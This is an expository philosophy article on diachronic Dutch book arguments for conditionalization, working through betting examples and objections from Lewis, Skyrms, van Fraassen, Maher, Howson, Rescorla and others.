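*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) turns the Teller and Lewis bets into a measure of how far a forecasting model is from coherence. The measure compares the model's direct forecast with the average of the forecasts it would give after each possible piece of evidence, weighted by the probability it gives that evidence. If D is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event, the largest share of the starting wealth that the bookmaker can take is D/(1 + D), which is zero only when the two forecasts agree. Our bettor gives "A and E" a probability of 0.10 directly, but their plan implies 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06,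 so D is 0.04 and the bookmaker can take about 3.8 per cent.

### False evidence and evidence of probability zero

Lewis also assumes that whatever the person learns is true. Suppose our bettor mistakes a lawn sprinkler for rain on a dry day, becomes certain of E, and sells the bet on A for $0.15. If the match goes ahead, they keep the 15 cents. After the four-cent loss on the first three bets, they finish 11 cents ahead, so the Dutch book fails.

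The bookmaker can repair the Dutch book by agreeing to call off the second bet too if it turns out not to be raining. A bettor who is certain of rain will accept this at the same price and lose four cents as before. Someone who is wrongly certain that it is dry is even easier to exploit, because they will give away tickets on rain. In *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, Michael Rescorla proves a general theorem that allows for false evidence. Pettigrew (2020) derives this theorem as a special case of a broader Dutch book argument in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*.

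The loss in the table is proportional to P(E), so it disappears when the evidence E has probability zero. Such evidence is common in science, because an exact measurement of a continuous quantity usually gives a result that had probability zero beforehand. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends the argument to these cases by testing the whole plan instead of the response to a single result.

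If a person will learn the exact latitude of the random point on the sphere, Rescorla's rule requires their planned prices for "west", averaged over any range of latitudes, to match today's price for "west" given that range. A plan to price "west" at 0.40 after every northern latitude breaks the rule. The bookmaker sells the person a bet on "west" for $0.50, called off unless the point is in the north, and buys it back for $0.40 if the person learns that the latitude is northern. A plan to price "west" at 0.40 only if the point is exactly on the equator does not break the rule, because that case adds nothing to any average.

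Rescorla proves that people who break this rule are open to a Dutch book and that people who follow it are safe. The result covers far more evidence than Lewis's, although it doesn't settle the price after any one result of probability zero. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2023) extends both halves of the proof to evidence that may be false.

### Losing on average

In Lewis's partition, the facts determine what the person will learn. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, consider cases in which what the person learns also depends on chance. In their example, Larry wants to see fireworks that are at the square, the marina or the park. A different bus line goes to each place, and he takes the first bus that comes. If he finds no fireworks there, he becomes convinced that the bus he just missed was the right one.

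At the marina, for example, he accepts a bet that pays him 9 if the fireworks are at the square and costs him 10 if they are at the park. He would accept matching bets at the other two places. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to end up at either of the two wrong places. He wins 9 at one and loses 10 at the other, so he loses 0.5 on average.

Catonini and Lanzani's argument has two results, one for certain losses and one for average losses. To avoid a set of bets that can lose and can never win, a person need only update each belief from the previous one by Bayes' rule, which combines a prior probability with the probability of the evidence in each possible state of the world. They can be mistaken about the probabilities of the evidence and still be safe from such bets.

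To avoid average losses like Larry's, a person must also get the probabilities of the evidence right and derive all their beliefs from a single prior. This prior can be a ranked list of probability functions, in which case the person uses the first function that gives the evidence a positive probability. Avoiding average losses requires more than coherence, since someone can be wrong about a bus timetable without contradicting themselves.

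### Shafer's derivation from Ville's principle

Shafer defends conditionalization without relying on a sure loss. He starts from a principle he names after the French mathematician Jean André Ville: if a set of probabilities is good, no strategy of betting against them will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Suppose that an opponent cannot do this by trading tickets on E (it is raining) at $0.40 and on "A and E" at $0.10. Shafer asks whether the opponent could do better by also trading tickets on A at $0.25 after learning that E is true.

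The new price of tickets on A after rain gives the opponent no new opportunity, because they can get the same results with the tickets available today. Suppose the opponent intends to buy four $1 tickets on A if it rains. They could instead buy four tickets on "A and E" now for $0.40 in total and sell one ticket on E for $0.40, at no net cost. They then gain $3 if it rains and the match is off, lose $1 if it rains and the match goes ahead, and neither gain nor lose if it stays dry. The later purchase has the same results.

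The substitution requires the opponent to decide today how many tickets they would buy if it rains. If they would buy four after drizzle and forty after a downpour, no single number of tickets on "A and E" bought today will match both purchases. This is why the person has to learn E "and nothing more", although Shafer allows extra information that would not help an opponent win.

Shafer's argument is closer to Skyrms's theorem than to Lewis's. It shows that $0.25 is a safe price after rain, but not that $0.15 is a dangerous one. It also concerns long runs of similar bets, since a single bet on the match cannot multiply anyone's money by much. The substitution works only if the opponent is sure to hear about the rain whenever it rains. If they might miss it, the tickets they bought today will still make or lose them money on wet days when they would not have made the later purchase. Shafer's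 derivation therefore needs a restriction on what people might learn, much as Lewis's does.

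## Whether a sure loss over time shows irrationality

The bettor who plans to price a cancellation at $0.15 after rain loses four cents whether or not it rains. To conclude that this bettor is irrational, Lewis also assumes that the bettor has a plan the bookmaker can use, that a person's prices on different days should agree, that the bettor takes each bet without looking ahead, and that we should judge the bettor by the standards of an ideal reasoner. Philosophers have attacked all four assumptions.

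### Bettors without a plan

The bookmaker chooses the first three bets based on the planned price. Suppose he chooses them for a price of $0.15, but the bettor never had a plan and names $0.30 after it rains. If the bookmaker then buys the bet on A at that price, the bettor finishes 11 cents ahead.

Mark Kaplan, Gilbert Harman and Bas van Fraassen objected to the assumption of a known plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen argued that no strategy guarantees a profit from someone who has not committed in advance to a particular departure from conditionalization.

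The bookmaker can sometimes guarantee a profit even if the bettor has not committed to changing their beliefs in a particular way. He does this by adding a side bet that he wins if their beliefs do not change as expected. Suppose the bettor thinks that if it rains, there is a 90 per cent chance that they will move to $0.15, and that whether they do so has no bearing on the match. Let F be "it rains and I move to $0.15". The price of F is 0.36, and the called-off price of A given F is still 0.25. The bookmaker can offer the bets from the Lewis and Teller argument with F in place of E, and the bettor loses 3.6 cents whatever happens.

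A definite probability of a definite shift is therefore enough to expose a person to a sure loss. But a person who has no such probability is safe from it, and the argument doesn't show that anyone must have one. Brian Skyrms, who defends the argument, agrees, writing in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (1993) that Lewis's proof "does not show that one must have an updating rule".

Lewis replied that being unable to foresee one's own response to evidence is another kind of irrationality. He may be right, but the Dutch book doesn't support this claim, because nobody can turn that kind of ignorance into a sure loss. The claim also seems harsh, since someone who commissions a house survey rarely knows what they will think of every report the surveyor might write.

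A narrower conclusion is safer. In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) distinguishes three rules called conditionalization. The first concerns how people actually change their beliefs when evidence arrives, the second how they are disposed to change them, and the third which changes they endorse in advance for each item in an evidence partition. Lewis's bets bear directly on plans and dispositions. A bettor who makes no plan, sees the rain and names $0.15 breaks the rule about actual changes, but there is no plan to criticize.

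Even for plans, the usual argument assumes that the plan allows only one response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew sees no good reason for this assumption, since Bayesians let people start from almost any coherent beliefs. In his example, a meteorologist is 60 per cent confident that a hurricane hit Panama City and 20 per cent confident that it hit Pensacola, with the rest divided between two towns outside Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalization raises her confidence in Panama City to 75 per cent. But her rule might instead allow either 70 or 80 per cent.

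A bookmaker who sells her the called-off bet at 75 cents cannot count on buying it back for less, because she may settle on 80. He can again use the side bet to guarantee a profit, but only if she already has a probability for settling on, say, 70 and thinks that this would be no evidence of where the storm went.

### Disagreeing with yourself

David Christensen objected in 1991 that prices held at different times need not agree. Suppose that once it rains, a husband prices a bet on cancellation at $0.25 and his wife prices it at $0.15. A bookmaker can sell the bet to him and buy the same bet from her, so the couple together is certain to lose $0.10. Neither of them is irrational, because people may disagree. Christensen asks why a person should not be equally free to disagree with their own earlier self.

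Colin Howson sides with him in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*. Someone who believes A today and not-A tomorrow has changed their mind, but they don't hold inconsistent beliefs at any one time. Howson grants that it would be foolish to trade with a bookmaker at both prices, but he denies that this has any bearing on whether the beliefs are consistent.

Howson then presents Lewis with a dilemma. If the bettor does not accept today that $0.15 is a fair price for A if it rains, the bookmaker has combined prices that the bettor never accepted together. If the bettor does accept it, they have two prices today for the same called-off bet, and the second day's trade adds nothing. He concludes that the argument is either unsound or trivial.

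### The Reflection principle

If disagreement over time were always a defect, people would also have to agree now with whatever they expect to believe later. The statistician Michael Goldstein and van Fraassen defended a principle of this kind in the 1980s, which van Fraassen named Reflection:

P(A given that my probability for A at time t will be r) = r.

Anyone who violates Reflection faces a Dutch book built from the same bets as Lewis's, with "my probability for A at time t will be r" in place of E. The side bet on F was an example, because the bettor priced A at $0.25 given that they would move to $0.15, and Reflection requires $0.15.

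Two cases suggest that people should sometimes violate Reflection. In Christensen's example, you have just swallowed a drug that will make you believe in an hour that you can fly, and will have no other effect. Suppose your price for a $1 bet on "I can fly" is $0.01 now and will be $0.99 then. A bookmaker can buy the bet from you now for $0.01 and sell it back to you in an hour for $0.99. You lose $0.98 whether or not you can fly. You could prevent this by becoming confident now that you will be able to fly, as Reflection requires.

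The other case comes from William Talbott. A woman is 99 per cent sure that she had spaghetti last night, and she did. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten this dinner, so her probability will be 0.10. The bookmaker sells her a bet that pays $1 if she had spaghetti last night. She pays $0.99 for it, and he buys it back a year later for $0.10. She loses $0.89, although her memory today is good and so is her estimate a year from now.

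*Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) uses a bet to show what follows if Reflection holds even when a drug will change your beliefs. A bookmaker will pay you $1 if you call a coin toss correctly and charge you $2 if you are wrong. You think heads and tails equally likely, so you decline. Someone then offers you a free, harmless pill that will make you certain of one result, though you don't know which. If you obey Reflection, you must think that this certainty will be correct, and that taking the pill will earn you a dollar. In fact you would only be guessing, and would lose 50 cents on average.

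Van Fraassen also defended Reflection without relying on bets. He argued that stating a probability is making a commitment, and that a person of integrity stands behind their commitments, including future ones. Saying "if I come to give A probability r, I may still be wrong to" would be like saying "if I promise to marry you, I may not do it". Maher answers that the comparison is faulty, because a person who violates Reflection only declines to endorse a future commitment now and does not expect to break it. Such a person is like someone who says "if I ever promise to marry you, I will be making a mistake".

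### Whether Lewis's argument falls with Reflection

The two Dutch books use the same bets, so it is hard to reject one and keep the other. Anna Mahtani asks in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* whether we should give up all arguments of this type. Howson thinks we should, and offers a case in which conditionalization goes wrong. In his case, you are certain of A but fear that a brain lesion will make you doubt it by tomorrow. Let B be "tomorrow my probability for A will be 0.6". Since you are certain of A, your probability for A given B is 1. But if B turns out true, your probability for A will be 0.6 by definition. Your beliefs today are reasonable, yet you can foresee that you will not conditionalize on B.

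The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock tried to separate Dutch books that show irrationality from those that don't by asking what the bookmaker has to know. In the spaghetti case, the woman must forget her first bet as well as her dinner, or she could work out from the bet what she had eaten. Only the bookmaker remembers that there is a bet to buy back, so he profits from knowledge that she lacks. Hitchcock's test answers Talbott's case well, but he acknowledges that it does not rule out the Dutch book in the flying drug case. That drug leaves your memory intact, so you know everything the bookmaker knows and still buy the ticket.

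Susan Vineberg argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the fault lies in the bettor's plan. The bettor already plans to move to 0.15 after rain while holding a called-off price of 0.25, so the conflict exists today. She admits that this resembles ordinary inconsistency less than breaking the probability axioms does, because the bettor has the called-off price now but will have the price of 0.15 only later. She also thinks the bookmaker's knowledge is irrelevant, since whether someone's beliefs conflict does not depend on who has noticed.

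Lewis held, as Armendt does, that a Dutch book shows that a person values the same transaction in two ways. In the match example, the transaction is selling a $1 bet on A for $0.15 if it rains. At today's prices this sale loses four cents on average, but under the plan it counts as fair. The bettor therefore values it today at both −$0.04 and zero.

In the drug case, by contrast, you now regard paying 99 cents for the flying ticket in an hour as a loss of 98 cents. You predict that you will then consider the price fair, but you don't consider it fair now, just as you can predict a friend's opinion without endorsing it. You also predict the brain lesion without planning it. If the fault is holding two valuations at once, Lewis's argument can succeed against plans that a person endorses without succeeding against predicted changes that the person regrets.

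This reading accepts the second half of Howson's dilemma, since it places the conflict between two valuations held today. But "trivial" is too strong, because a price for A if it rains is not the same thing as a price for A if I learn that it is raining. The two coincide only for someone who will learn of the rain if and only if it rains. Lewis's evidence partition guarantees this, and his argument shows how the two prices then constrain each other.

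Rachael Briggs proposed a formal "suppositional test" to separate the two Dutch books. It is meant to show that people who break the rule of conditionalization are incoherent, while people who violate Reflection merely doubt themselves. Mahtani objects that the test is too strict because it counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherent.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, suggests a different standard, modelled on logic. An agent is incoherent if they would accept bets that lose money under every interpretation of the sentences involved. An agent whose prices break the probability axioms would accept such bets. The Dutch book for Reflection does not show incoherence in this sense, because the bookmaker profits from the second trade only if "my probability for A will be r" is about the bettor's own future prices. Mahtani leaves open whether Lewis's argument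 does.

Rescorla reaches a similar result with a different argument in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016). The bookmaker's strategy against someone who violates Reflection guarantees a profit only if he can read that person's degrees of belief infallibly. Rescorla sees no reason to consider only bookmakers with this power, and once we allow for others, the loss is no longer sure. He too leaves the question of conditionalization open. Both authors therefore give reasons to reject the Reflection argument that do not automatically defeat Lewis's argument, but neither gives a positive defence of Lewis's argument.

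### Seeing the Dutch book coming

A bettor who knows their own plan can also work out what the bookmaker is doing. Isaac Levi argued in 1987 that such a bettor would refuse the first bets, and Maher developed the objection with an example about drinking.

You are sure that you cannot drive safely after ten drinks, but you are also sure that after ten drinks you would be certain you could. You think there is an even chance that you will have ten drinks tonight. The bookmaker offers one bet now, and a second only if you have the ten drinks. The table gives your gains in units of value.

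| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You get drunk and could drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| You get drunk and could not | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| You stay sober | −1 | no bet | −1 |

Taken alone, the first bet looks good because you expect to win 2 half the time and lose 1 half the time, for an average gain of 0.5. But you can foresee that you would accept the second bet when drunk, so accepting the first leads to a certain loss of 1. Maher concludes that you should refuse the first bet. He compares the second offer to a tax. If you think rain is 50 per cent likely, you can still refuse an even-money bet on it when you know that the government will tax your winnings. He thinks Lewis's argument fails for the same reason.

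Skyrms replies that Maher tacitly assumes that the bookmaker leaves if the bettor refuses the first bet. Suppose the bettor turns down all three bets on the match today. If it rains, the bookmaker will still offer to buy a bet on A for $0.15, and the bettor will still accept, because that is their planned price. That sale loses four cents on average at today's prices, so refusing is worth exactly as much as accepting. If the bookmaker pays the bettor an extra tenth of a cent on each trade, the bettor will prefer to make all the bets, knowing that they guarantee a loss.

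The bookmaker's offer is also credible. Suppose he starts with the same probabilities as the bettor and conditionalizes. After rain he values the bet on A at 25 cents, so he will gladly buy it for 15, whatever happened the day before. Skyrms concludes that conditionalization is the best update plan to choose. Trading with this bookmaker is worth zero on average under that plan and less under any other.

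The reply answers the objection, but it makes the argument depend on an average loss instead of a sure one. A bettor who refuses today's bets keeps 15 cents if it rains and the match goes ahead, but the planned sale still loses them money on average.

The reply also works for the drinker. If you refuse the first bet and get drunk, the bookmaker can still offer the second, on which you expect, while sober, to lose 3. With an even chance of getting drunk, refusing the first bet is worth −1.5 and accepting it is worth −1, so the sure loss is the better option. It is a kind of insurance against your own drunken judgement, which you are not wrong to distrust. Skyrms's result therefore cannot distinguish a bad plan from a well-founded fear about oneself. The difference must again lie in whether the person endorses the later price. Someone who is free to choose conditionalization and doesn't can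 be criticized for it, but the drinker may not have that choice.

Even when you have a free choice, you can sometimes expect to do better by choosing something that will make you violate conditionalization. In another of Maher's cases, you can ask a man, Persi, how a coin will land before you bet on it. You win $1 if you are right and lose $2 if you are wrong. You think there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, but he is so persuasive that talking to him would leave you certain that he is right. Conditionalization would make you only 90 per cent confident. Talking to him still has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, while not talking to him is worth nothing.

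Maher concludes that conditionalization is a reasonable rule when other things are equal, but not a universal requirement. Other things are not equal in this case, because you cannot get Persi's information without the excess confidence. Skyrms agrees that rationality does not demand coherence "at all costs".

### Bettors with ordinary limits

Lewis's bettor becomes certain of some proposition and changes every other price to match. Often, though, people only become more confident. Suppose the bettor looks through a misted window and raises the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.8. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases:

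new P(A) = old P(A given E) × new P(E) + old P(A given not-E) × new P(not-E).

If the bettor's probability for a cancellation given a dry day is 0.05, their new probability for a cancellation is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21. When the new P(E) is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

Jeffrey's rule amounts to keeping the called-off prices fixed while the probability of rain changes. Brad Armendt showed in 1980 that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who plans to change those prices. Suppose the bettor plans to lower the called-off price of A given E to $0.15 after looking through the window. Today the bookmaker sells the bettor the called-off bet for $0.25 and a $0.04 ticket that pays $0.10 if it rains, and later buys back the called-off bet for $0.15. The bettor loses $0.04 whether or not it rains, even though they are still uncertain of the weather when they make each trade.

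This argument has the same limits as Lewis's. It counts against planning to change the called-off price, but not against changing it unexpectedly. Howson finds it plausible that more confidence in rain should not change the called-off price, but thinks nobody has proved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey himself did not treat fixed conditional probabilities as a strict requirement.

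New ideas cause a different difficulty, because Pettigrew's version of the argument assumes that a person has probabilities for the same propositions before and after learning, including every proposition they might learn. Suppose that our bettor sees the rain, realizes for the first time that the stadium might have a roof, and lowers their price for a cancellation to $0.15. Yesterday they had no probability for "the stadium has a roof", so they could not have planned for this moment and cannot conditionalize on that proposition now. A bookmaker could have foreseen the change only by thinking of the roof before the bettor did.

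Conditionalization also makes it hard to correct a mistake. The bettor might realize on a wet morning that $0.25 was a careless price, because they had ignored how well the pitch drains. If they knew about the drainage all along, the rule does not allow them to change the price. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos complained in *Against conditionalization* that such a requirement makes belief unreasonably rigid, and Levi made a similar complaint.

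Lewis answered that he was advising a subject without our limits. An ideal subject has already thought of the roof and the drainage, and never needs to correct a careless price. Howson rejects the Dutch book but takes a similar position. He thinks conditionalization describes how an ideal reasoner responds to new information, provided the information is not about the reasoner's own beliefs. Lewis's answer protects the rule from examples of forgetfulness and oversight, but it leaves open how closely people with those failings should follow it. Someone who has just noticed an error would do worse by imitating an ideal reasoner who had nothing to correct.

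Some of the challenges do not obviously depend on human limits. Arntzenius (2016), in *Some problems for conditionalization and reflection*, presents five puzzles in which, he argues, rational people violate both conditionalization and reflection. A more recent puzzle concerns the word "if". Someone rolls a fair die, and you consider the statement "if it landed low, it landed on two", where low means one, two or three. You would naturally give this a probability of 1/3. You then learn that the die landed even. Two is the only low even number, so you become certain of the statement. But conditionalization allows you a probability of at most 2/3, because the probability of "it landed even, and if it landed low it landed on two" is at most 1/3, and you divide that by the 1/2 probability of "even".

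According to Lewis's argument, these natural judgements should expose you to a sure loss. You pay $11 for a bet that returns $25 if the die lands even, and for $10 you sell a $30 bet on "it landed even, and if it landed low it landed on two". If the die lands even, you then pay $25 for a $30 bet on the "if" statement alone. You lose a dollar however the die lands. McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, argue that the judgements may not be exploitable. The sure loss requires "if it landed low, it landed on two" to express the same proposition before and after you learn that the die landed even. If its meaning changes with what you know, the bet you buy on it does not cancel the one you sold, and the loss is no longer guaranteed.
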